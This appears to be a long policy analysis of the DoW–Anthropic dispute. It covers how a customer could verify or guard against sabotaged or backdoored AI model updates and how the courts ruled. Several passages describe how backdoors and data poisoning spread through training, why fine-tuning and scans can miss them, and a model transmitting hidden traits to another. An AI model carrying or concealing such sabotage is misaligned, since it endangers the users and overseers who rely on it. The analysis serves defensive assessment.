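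Later research has made the proofs more exact, but only for small models. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed that an auditor can reproduce a training run exactly on a different type of chip if the developer trains at higher precision and shares some of the rounding decisions. Their largest model had 117 million weights. The same year, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, which produces a zero-knowledge proof of training, so the verifier never sees the data. Checking the proof takes about 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 images per step. A model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger than that classifier and processes far more data in each step.

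Fine-tuning is more realistic to verify. If DoW already trusts a version and Anthropic trains it for two more days, a verifier with similar machines could rerun all the additional training. Some of that training may use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a program scores them. The record would then have to include every answer and score. DoW would still have to trust the earlier version, and someone would have to judge whether the listed data were harmful.

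### Tools that nobody inspected

Rerunning the training with the developer's own software would also reproduce any tampering in that software. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer.

Thompson's altered compiler added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Whenever it compiled a new compiler, it inserted both the password alteration and the instructions for copying the alterations. He could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and anyone who read it would find nothing wrong. Each new compiler would still add the password. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

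In 2005, David A. Wheeler described a practical way to check whether a compiler has been tampered with. An inspector compiles the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. An inspector could try something similar by retraining a model with independently written software, but rounding differences would usually give the retrained model different weights. Exact reproduction of the kind Srivastava and colleagues achieved would help if it worked for much larger models.

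Developers also use existing models to write training examples and grade answers, which gives hidden behaviour another way to spread. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on those numbers. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models.

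An inspector reading the training data would have seen only numbers. A useful record therefore has to identify every model that wrote or graded the examples, and someone has to check those models too. Since developers often train new versions with help from older ones, a backdoor in an old version could affect newer ones long after DoW has stopped using the old one.

### Rules against a disloyal insider

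Under a two-person rule, nobody can change the data, code or finished weights without someone else's approval. The US military has long used such rules for nuclear weapons. A developer can enforce the rule in software by accepting a change only if two people have signed it, and by sending the log of changes to a machine that neither of them controls.

A saboteur shouldn't be able to choose who reviews their change, because they could choose an accomplice. Suppose 200 employees can approve changes and three of them work for a foreign government. If one of the three proposes a change and the software assigns another employee at random to review it, the chance of getting an accomplice is about 1 per cent.

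Even a loyal reviewer may not notice the problem. If someone hides 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 ordinary ones, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and it may look harmless. Two-person rules are better at stopping crude changes, such as the May 2025 change to Grok's instructions, which someone made by bypassing xAI's review process.

Insiders can also earn trust before doing any harm. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most Linux systems, for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, they released versions containing a backdoor that allowed remote access. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the public source code,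 so comparing the two would have revealed a discrepancy. Investigators could identify the account from the records, but not who was behind it or what they wanted.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its model weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. The controls were mainly meant to prevent theft, and the company's standard at the time did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. A person allowed to edit training data may be able to sabotage a model without touching the weights, so DoW would also need to ask about controls on the data.

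DoW is concerned about Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic answered in its brief that many leading AI companies employ foreign nationals. This is a good reason not to single Anthropic out, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A two-person rule wouldn't help if the company's leaders ordered the sabotage, because they could choose both people.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

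Someone who doesn't answer to those leaders could check the records as the company makes them. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having third-party evaluators embedded in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match the commitment. The essay was about slowing the development of dangerous AI, but evaluators with enough access could also provide assurance to military customers.

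An evaluator could pick a training change at random, read the training examples, compare them with the stated reason and interview the engineer responsible. They could also check whether the release notes mention every restriction the company deliberately trained into the model. A company planning an undisclosed restriction would have to deceive the evaluator or keep the work out of the records, and more employees would probably have to know about it.

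A modest precedent is METR's review of a report Anthropic published in October 2025 on the risk that its models might themselves carry out sabotage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. The review was about what the models might do on their own, so METR didn't have to consider whether Anthropic's leaders were lying about their intentions.

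The pledges' usefulness to DoW depends on what the evaluators can see, who pays them, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can report a concern directly to DoW. Claude Gov has its own training, some of which may involve classified material, so an evaluator without a security clearance might see only the commercial edition. Neither company's pledge is evidence about a particular version until an evaluator has examined how the company trained that version.

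### What DoW inferred from Anthropic's conduct

DoW had no evidence from the training, so it relied on Anthropic's conduct. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael's memorandum of 2 March was DoW's only analysis for the section 3252 designation, and it described a risk that had grown during the negotiations. Michael wrote that Anthropic had insisted on restrictions that went beyond the law, then demanded an approval role in operations and become increasingly hostile in the press. Finally, he wrote, Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations that he considered clearly permitted.

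Anthropic's restrictions on military use of Claude are weak evidence of a new danger because they had been in place for two years. During that time, DoW gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. DoW's demand that the company drop the restrictions was new. The restrictions do show that Anthropic's leaders have strong views about how the military should use Claude, which could give them a motive to hide a restriction in a later version.

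The alleged approval role came from Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions if DoW called the company. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and the company says it proposed contract language disavowing a veto. A commander could reasonably object to having to phone the company, but a company planning to interfere secretly would have little reason to ask for a phone call.

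Anthropic's public statements clearly angered DoW. The record contains no discussion of the company as untrustworthy, or as a supply chain risk, until after the dispute became public. Michael later also cited an internal memo in which Amodei accused DoW and OpenAI of lying about their agreement. Private messages can reveal more than press statements, and this one was hostile, but as the court describes it, the memo complains about politics and a rival and contains no hint of a plan to tamper with Claude. It also appeared in the press the day after DoW completed the designation, so it can't have been one of the original reasons for it.

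The question about the operation could have been the most serious ground, because it concerned real military work. Michael said an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies DoW with operational software. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told DoW before the designation that the company had no objection. The software supplier's notes of the conversation would be better evidence than either side's description.

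Judge Lin found no articulable basis for expecting covert sabotage and wrote that it would be a surprising end to months of cordial negotiations. In the same dispute, the D.C. Circuit's majority drew the narrower conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as MeriTalk reports. That conclusion doesn't require hostility and is easier to defend, although the two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract.

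### Would a saboteur have refused to sign?

Anthropic argues that if it had wanted to disrupt military operations, it would have accepted the DoW's terms and stayed in the supply chain. By refusing, it drew attention to itself and risked losing the access a saboteur needs. It could in theory have objected in public to appear honest, but that would have jeopardized its access without reliably hiding its intent.

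Anthropic's refusal to sign is strong evidence that it had no plan to harm DoW before the negotiations. It is less convincing against DoW's claim that Anthropic might turn to sabotage after failing to get its way. It also has little bearing on whether a foreign agent inside the company might sabotage the model, since the agent would have no say over the contract. The refusal can even make an undisclosed restriction more likely, because a company that sincerely objects to certain uses may be more likely than an indifferent one to secretly train the model against them.

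DoW's position makes accepting its contract terms look less reassuring. Its lawyers first said DoW would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted the terms. They later said DoW feared secret changes regardless of its contractual rights. Anthropic pointed out that different terms would do nothing about a real saboteur, foreign employees or the opacity of the model. Accepting the terms might remove one source of conflict, but DoW couldn't tell from a signed contract what was in the next version.

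### What DoW's later dealings reveal

DoW kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a hostile party. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally completed the designation, Michael sent the company revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had also ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. At the 24 February meeting, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security.

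In April, Anthropic announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited by the court. The agency is part of DoW, so the reports are more awkward for the government than interest from a civilian department would have been.

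Judge Lin considered these dealings inconsistent with a genuine belief that Anthropic might poison its models. But DoW may have kept Claude for six months because it had no replacement ready, and the agency may have tested Mythos on isolated machines. Michael may also have thought that a deal would remove Anthropic's motive for sabotage, though this explanation conflicts with the government's later claim that the danger existed regardless of the contract's terms.

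The D.C. Circuit's majority used DoW's continued interest in a deal for a different purpose. According to The National Law Review, it noted that DoW kept pursuing the commercial relationship after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI, which suggested that DoW was not punishing the company for its opinions. Both courts used DoW's behaviour to infer its reasons. That behaviour is little direct evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but it suggests that DoW had no secret evidence of a plot, since officials with such evidence would be unlikely to describe a deal as very close.

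### Putting numbers on the suspicion

DoW can use Bayes' rule to work out how far evidence like this should change its mind. The figures below are illustrative. Suppose DoW starts with a 0.1 per cent probability that a new version contains sabotage, or odds of 1 to 999. It multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, as with the tests of rented services. The ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the version is sabotaged than if it isn't.

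If DoW is right that conduct like Anthropic's is five times as likely from a saboteur as from an honest developer, the odds of sabotage become 5 to 999 and its probability rises to about 0.5 per cent. If Anthropic is right that its conduct is one-fifth as likely from a saboteur, the probability falls to about 0.02 per cent. The two sides differ by a factor of 25 on how strongly the conduct indicates sabotage, but on either view the version is very probably free of it.

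Michael's four grounds all arose from one argument about how DoW could use Claude, so it would be a mistake to count each separately. If they were independent and each had a ratio of five, the combined ratio would be 5⁴, or 625, and the probability would rise to about 38 per cent. But a company that insists on restrictions is also likely to discuss exceptions, defend its position in the press and ask how the military is using its model. Once DoW has taken the first ground into account, the other three add much less evidence.

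Suppose DoW scans the version with a tool that catches 60 per cent of sabotaged versions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones. Among 100,000 versions, 100 would be sabotaged. The scan would flag 60 of these and 999 sound versions, so a flagged version would have about a 5.7 per cent chance of being sabotaged. A version that passed the scan would have a 0.04 per cent chance.

The table combines the scan with the two views of Anthropic's conduct, assuming that the conduct doesn't affect how well the scan works.

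| View of the conduct | Before the scan | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence either way | 0.1% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| Five times likelier from a saboteur | 0.5% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Five times less likely from a saboteur | 0.02% | 1.2% | 0.008% |

An alarm changes the odds by a factor of 60, far more than either side's view of the conduct does. Such a shift would justify a serious investigation, but even the 23 per cent figure is well short of proof. A second alarm would help only if it came from a different kind of check, because an odd but harmless behaviour that set off the first scan would probably set off a similar one too.

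Nobody has measured the main inputs to these calculations. The 0.1 per cent is a guess because there is no reliable count of sabotaged versions, and any count would miss sabotage that was never detected. If the starting probability were 1 per cent, an alarm would raise it to about 38 per cent, and if it were 0.01 per cent, to only 0.6 per cent. The factor of five is also a guess, because DoW has no group of AI developers known to be saboteurs whose negotiations it could compare with Anthropic's.

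The scan's accuracy is also uncertain. Published detectors have caught most triggers of some kinds and none of others, mainly in models much smaller than Claude. If a skilled developer could hide its work well enough that the scan caught only 5 per cent of cases, a clean result would lower the probability from 0.1 per cent to 0.096 per cent.

The false alarm rate is the easiest of these numbers to estimate more accurately. DoW could scan versions from several suppliers and investigate every alarm, although it would have to assume that most of the versions were sound. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, it would need to scan about 300 sound versions without a false alarm. Few suppliers have released that many large models, so DoW would probably have to include smaller ones, and the rate might be different for a model the size of Claude.

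## Reducing dependence on any single update

If a scan raises an alarm, the chance that a version is sabotaged might be nearly one in four, which is too high to ignore but isn't proof. DoW can still limit the harm a bad update could do. Large organisations already take most of these precautions with other important software, and they help whether the cause is a policy, an accident or sabotage. Each precaution leaves a gap, so a customer would normally combine several.

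| Measure | What it protects against | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer installs every change itself | Changes made without its knowledge | Staff time and slower repairs | Anything hidden in a version it installs |
| Last approved version kept ready | A new version that turns out to be bad | Storage, spare machines and practice | Harm done before anyone notices, and faults in both versions |
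| Staged release | Common faults reaching everyone at once | Running two versions side by side | Rare triggers and faults timed for later |
| Notice and change log | Surprise restrictions | Paperwork and delay | Changes the supplier hides or doesn't know about |
| Escrow of weights | A supplier that fails or refuses to deliver | Fees and a higher risk of theft | Sabotage in the stored weights |
| Second supplier's model | Faults in only one of the models | Another contract, and staff to resolve disagreements | Faults the models share |
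| Open-weight model | Withdrawal or replacement by the developer | Engineers, chips and often a weaker model | Backdoors in the published weights |
| In-house fine-tuning | Unwanted refusals | Expertise and new tests | Backdoors that survive the training, and the customer's own disloyal staff |

### Installation, staged release and rollback

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, the security company that later tested DeepSeek-R1, sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon security program. The file made the program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike traced the failure to a bug in the software it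 used to check such files, and no evidence has emerged that it was deliberate.

Some customers had set Falcon to stay one or two releases behind the newest. Their computers crashed too, because the setting applied to the program but not to its configuration files. A customer of an AI developer would make the same mistake if it controlled the installation of new weights but let the developer change the classifiers or standing instructions at will.

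CrowdStrike later began releasing such files in stages. A military unit that sends 20,000 prompts a day could do the same with a new model by sending it 1 per cent of its prompts for a week, or 1,400 in total. If a fault affects one prompt in 200, the unit should see about seven failures while the old version handles the rest of the prompts. If the fault has a trigger that occurs once in ten million prompts, the unit will almost certainly see no failures.

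Keeping the old version ready lets the customer go back quickly, but only after someone notices the fault. If a new version gives subtly bad advice in one answer out of 1,000, or 20 a day, and the customer takes 60 days to notice, it will have received 1,200 bad answers. Restoring the old version might take only an hour, but people may already have acted on those answers. The customer can recheck them only if it has logged which version produced each one. If the outbreak of a war triggers the sabotage, the first failures may do the most damage, and rollback will come too late to prevent them.

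The customer also has to keep the instructions, adapters and serving software that worked with the old version, and practise switching back to it. Even then, the old version may have the same backdoor, for example if a poisoned web page was in the training data for both.

### When the supplier cuts off the service

Rollback doesn't help if the supplier runs the service and stops providing it. Ukraine's forces faced this risk in 2022 because they relied heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. That September, Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone-boat attack on the Russian fleet. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this to say there had been none. The refusal was a policy decision, and Musk has defended it openly.

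In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious episode. Three people familiar with the matter said Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

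If the Reuters account is right, Musk deliberately disabled a service in the middle of an operation, without warning the soldiers who depended on it. His reported motive, fear that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons, makes this a policy decision. But the soldiers could tell only that the service had failed, not why, so for them it would have been very close to sabotage.

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit was much more open. In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and found evidence supporting parts of the report. In September it told the Israeli defence ministry that it was disabling some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, and announced the decision publicly. This was also a policy decision, since Microsoft's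 terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the original story, so it seems to have had an alternative available.

These cases support Thayer's argument that depending on a supplier is risky even if the supplier intends no sabotage, but they are a poor match for Claude Gov. SpaceX and Microsoft could act because they ran the services, whereas Anthropic has said in sworn evidence that it can't access a deployed model. A contractor that rents a model from Anthropic's commercial service would be a closer match.

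A customer can reduce this risk by taking control of the service. According to the New York Times, the Pentagon bought several hundred Starlink terminals for Ukraine in 2023 under a deal that let it decide where they would work. The equivalent for an AI model is running the weights on the customer's own machines.

If the supplier won't allow that, the parties can put the weights in escrow. A neutral company stores them with the serving software and instructions, and gives them to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing the service. The customer should test the deposit from time to time, because a missing file could make it useless. Escrow doesn't protect against a version that was poisoned before it was deposited. It also adds little for a customer that already has the weights, unless the deposit includes what the customer would need to produce a successor.

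DoW has long wanted that kind of independence. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the armed forces lacked the technical data they needed to change their maintenance plans for aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that DoW published a guide in August 2025 on acquiring the rights to maintain and upgrade AI systems, if necessary without the original contractor. He argues that DoW undermined this strategy within months by threatening Anthropic. The rights would let DoW fine-tune a model but wouldn't give it the data, chips and engineers needed to train a frontier model from scratch.

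A contract can also require a supplier to keep working during a dispute. Trope points to FAR 52.233-1, a standard clause from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. It requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" until the parties resolve their disagreement. A contractor that stops risks breaching its contract and getting a bad performance record, which could make it lose later work. The clause binds the company that signed the government contract, which may be a cloud company or defence contractor rather than the developer. It also can't force anyone to comply during an emergency, when a legal remedy may come too late.

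### A second model as a cross-check

A customer could keep another supplier's model as a spare, or give both models the same questions and have a person examine any disagreement. The second use offers some protection against hidden triggers, even if no one knows what they are. If a trigger makes one model give bad answers about a particular strait, the other will probably answer as before, so their answers will start to differ.

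This works less well if the models make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

Suppose two models each get 5 per cent of 10,000 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 25 questions. But if the second model also gets 40 per cent of the first model's missed questions wrong, both are wrong on 200. If they give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of these, comparing their answers would miss 120 errors.

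The models would also disagree on 680 of the 10,000 questions. A unit sending 20,000 prompts a day would have about 1,360 disagreements to examine, so it would probably have to reserve the cross-check for its most important decisions. Questions with no agreed right answer would add to the total and be harder to resolve.

Sabotage can also reach both suppliers. They may train their models on the same poisoned web pages, or one may train its model on the other's answers, as happened with the smaller model that picked up DeepSeek-R1's behaviour. If both suppliers use the same cloud company, someone there could interfere with both models. A customer should ask what two suppliers have in common before counting them as independent.

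### Open weights and in-house training

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. They can't withdraw or alter a copy the customer already has. The customer can also have any number of inspectors examine the model, because its weights are already public. For a small, well-defined job such as translation, an open model that has had years of public scrutiny may be a safer choice than a more capable one that few outsiders have examined.

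However, public scrutiny doesn't guarantee that anyone has found a backdoor. DeepSeek-R1 had been public for ten months before CrowdStrike reported its odd behaviour with politically sensitive prompts. Many of the strongest open models come from China, and Congress has told DoW to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Using an open model also makes the customer responsible for running and securing it.

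Fine-tuning such a model in-house lets the customer remove refusals or add military knowledge without waiting for a supplier. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, as the *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed with safety training. It also gives the customer's employees and contractors a chance to plant one. DoW would then need two-person rules and signed training records for its own staff, much like those it might demand from Anthropic.

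### The cost of staying on an old version

A customer could avoid bad updates by installing none, but this would work only for a while because models improve quickly. OSWorld tests how well a model uses a computer to complete everyday tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, completed 42.2 per cent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4 per cent that September, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 72.7 per cent in February 2026. A customer still using Sonnet 4 by then would have had a model that failed about twice as often as the best Claude model available.

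These are a developer's results on a published test. Opus models are also larger than Sonnet models, so not all of the gain came from better training. The test doesn't cover military work, where the improvement may be smaller. Still, gains of this size support Judge Katsas's view that an armed force can't keep the same model for long.

The harm from delaying an update also depends on the job. If an update would raise accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent, a unit that sends 20,000 prompts a day will get about 24,000 additional wrong answers by delaying it for 30 days. Assuming a 0.1 per cent probability of sabotage, which the extra month would certainly expose, the delay is worthwhile only if sabotage would do more harm than 24 million ordinary errors. If the month would expose only half of sabotaged versions, the threshold doubles to 48 million errors.

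Sabotage seems unlikely to do much damage in translation and routine drafting, so the unit should probably update. For a system that helps identify incoming missiles, a single failure at the wrong moment could be worse than years of small mistakes. A longer delay might be justified there, but only if DoW spends the time on checks that could find the problem.

An old version also needs some upkeep. Engineers have to fix security flaws in the software that runs it, and its answers won't reflect new weapons or political events unless someone supplies that information in its instructions or documents. A contractor that rents a model can't keep it indefinitely, because developers retire old versions. Anthropic's public policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model from its commercial service.

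### Duties to disclose a change

A contract can require the developer to announce each update in advance and list what it deliberately changed, including new refusals, new standing instructions and any change to a classifier. It can also require the developer to report side effects it discovers later. These terms wouldn't stop a saboteur, but an undisclosed restriction would become a clear breach of contract, and an honest developer would have to check for the kinds of change the customer cares about.

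Federal rules provide little of this automatically. DoW's standard clause on supply chain risk requires contractors to mitigate the risk but doesn't mention model updates. FAR 52.204-30, which implements FASCSA orders, prohibits contractors from using certain products. According to the National Law Review, it covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract", and contractors are unsure whether that includes an accounting or personnel system. The clause doesn't govern changes to a permitted model.

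An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office comes closer. It tells agencies to write contracts that require suppliers to notify them before adding new AI features. But it exempts national security systems, so it doesn't cover the military uses at issue in the Anthropic case.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, takes a broader approach. Section 1513 directs DoW to develop security requirements for AI suppliers, covering risks such as tampering, poisoned data and disloyal insiders, and to add them to its contracting rules. Section 1533 creates a team to develop a common way of assessing the models DoW uses. Neither section requires a developer to report every change to a model, though DoW could include that duty in its rules.

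The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers. Incident reports would help DoW learn from failures elsewhere, but they would usually arrive after the harm. For now, a military customer that wants advance notice of model changes has to negotiate for it.

### The dispute over "less intrusive measures"

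These alternatives matter legally because DoW must rule out "less intrusive measures" before it excludes a supplier under either statute. Under section 3252, DoW must also tell congressional committees which measures it considered and why they would not work.

Hegseth sent the committees six identical notices that discussed no alternatives. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found only boilerplate on the subject in DoW's file. In a declaration for the lawsuit, Michael asserted that DoW had considered less restrictive means, but he did not elaborate. Judge Lin inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without doing the analysis. She had already written in her preliminary order in March (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that DoW "flouted" this safeguard.

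The judge wrote in March that DoW "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she responded to DoW's objection about subcontractors that build on Claude. She wrote that the objection was not in the memorandum behind the designation and that ordinary purchasing rules seemed able to deal with it. She cited a rule against subcontracts worth more than $45,000 with companies that the government has debarred or suspended.

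That rule might not have solved DoW's problem. DoW would first have had to begin debarment or suspension proceedings against Anthropic, and the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the standard version of Claude. Even so, DoW should have explained why narrower contract terms wouldn't have been enough.

TechNet and three other trade associations made a similar case to the D.C. Circuit in *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), arguing that DoW had treated a disagreement over commercial terms as a supply chain risk and bypassed the established procedures. The brief points out that section 4713 lets an agency act on a single purchase or a class of purchases, or withhold approval from a subcontractor. DoW could therefore have excluded Claude only from weapons contracts, for example.

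Small software companies had more practical objections. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) told the court that its members often can't afford to replace their code or AI tools at short notice. One of its examples is a contractor whose product uses more than 800 open-source packages and who can't find out which ones were written or edited with Claude. The association contrasted how Anthropic was treated with the exclusion of a communications equipment maker, a process that began in 2018 and included several rounds of public comment over the following years. Congress started that process, so it isn't a close legal precedent, but it gave suppliers time to adapt.

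The D.C. Circuit accepted DoW's approach. According to the National Law Review, the majority allowed Hegseth to choose a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Anthropic had argued that the designation labeled it a security threat, which ending its contract would not have done. The judges thought a termination that gave the same reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

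The D.C. Circuit had shown similar deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how DoW obtains vital AI technology during a war.

The two courts also disagreed about whether DoW's procedural failings mattered. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic's request for a rehearing quotes the majority as saying that more process beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Judge Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had received more complete information.

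The majority's argument for a clean break has some merit. Reviewing every use of Claude would have taken time, and DoW might have had to repeat parts of the review as the model changed. But DoW's Chief Information Officer ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days, so DoW already had to find every system that used them. Once it had found them, it could have judged fairly quickly which systems were dangerous enough to need immediate action.

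DoW could also have refused any new version of Claude during those 180 days and kept running the one it had approved. The drawbacks would have been small over such a short period, and DoW's own networks would have been protected from a poisoned update, the danger it was still asserting in California. This wouldn't have helped if the approved version was already poisoned, or protected contractors whose products relied on Anthropic's commercial service. DoW would have needed a separate measure for those contractors, such as a ban on rented models in its most sensitive systems.
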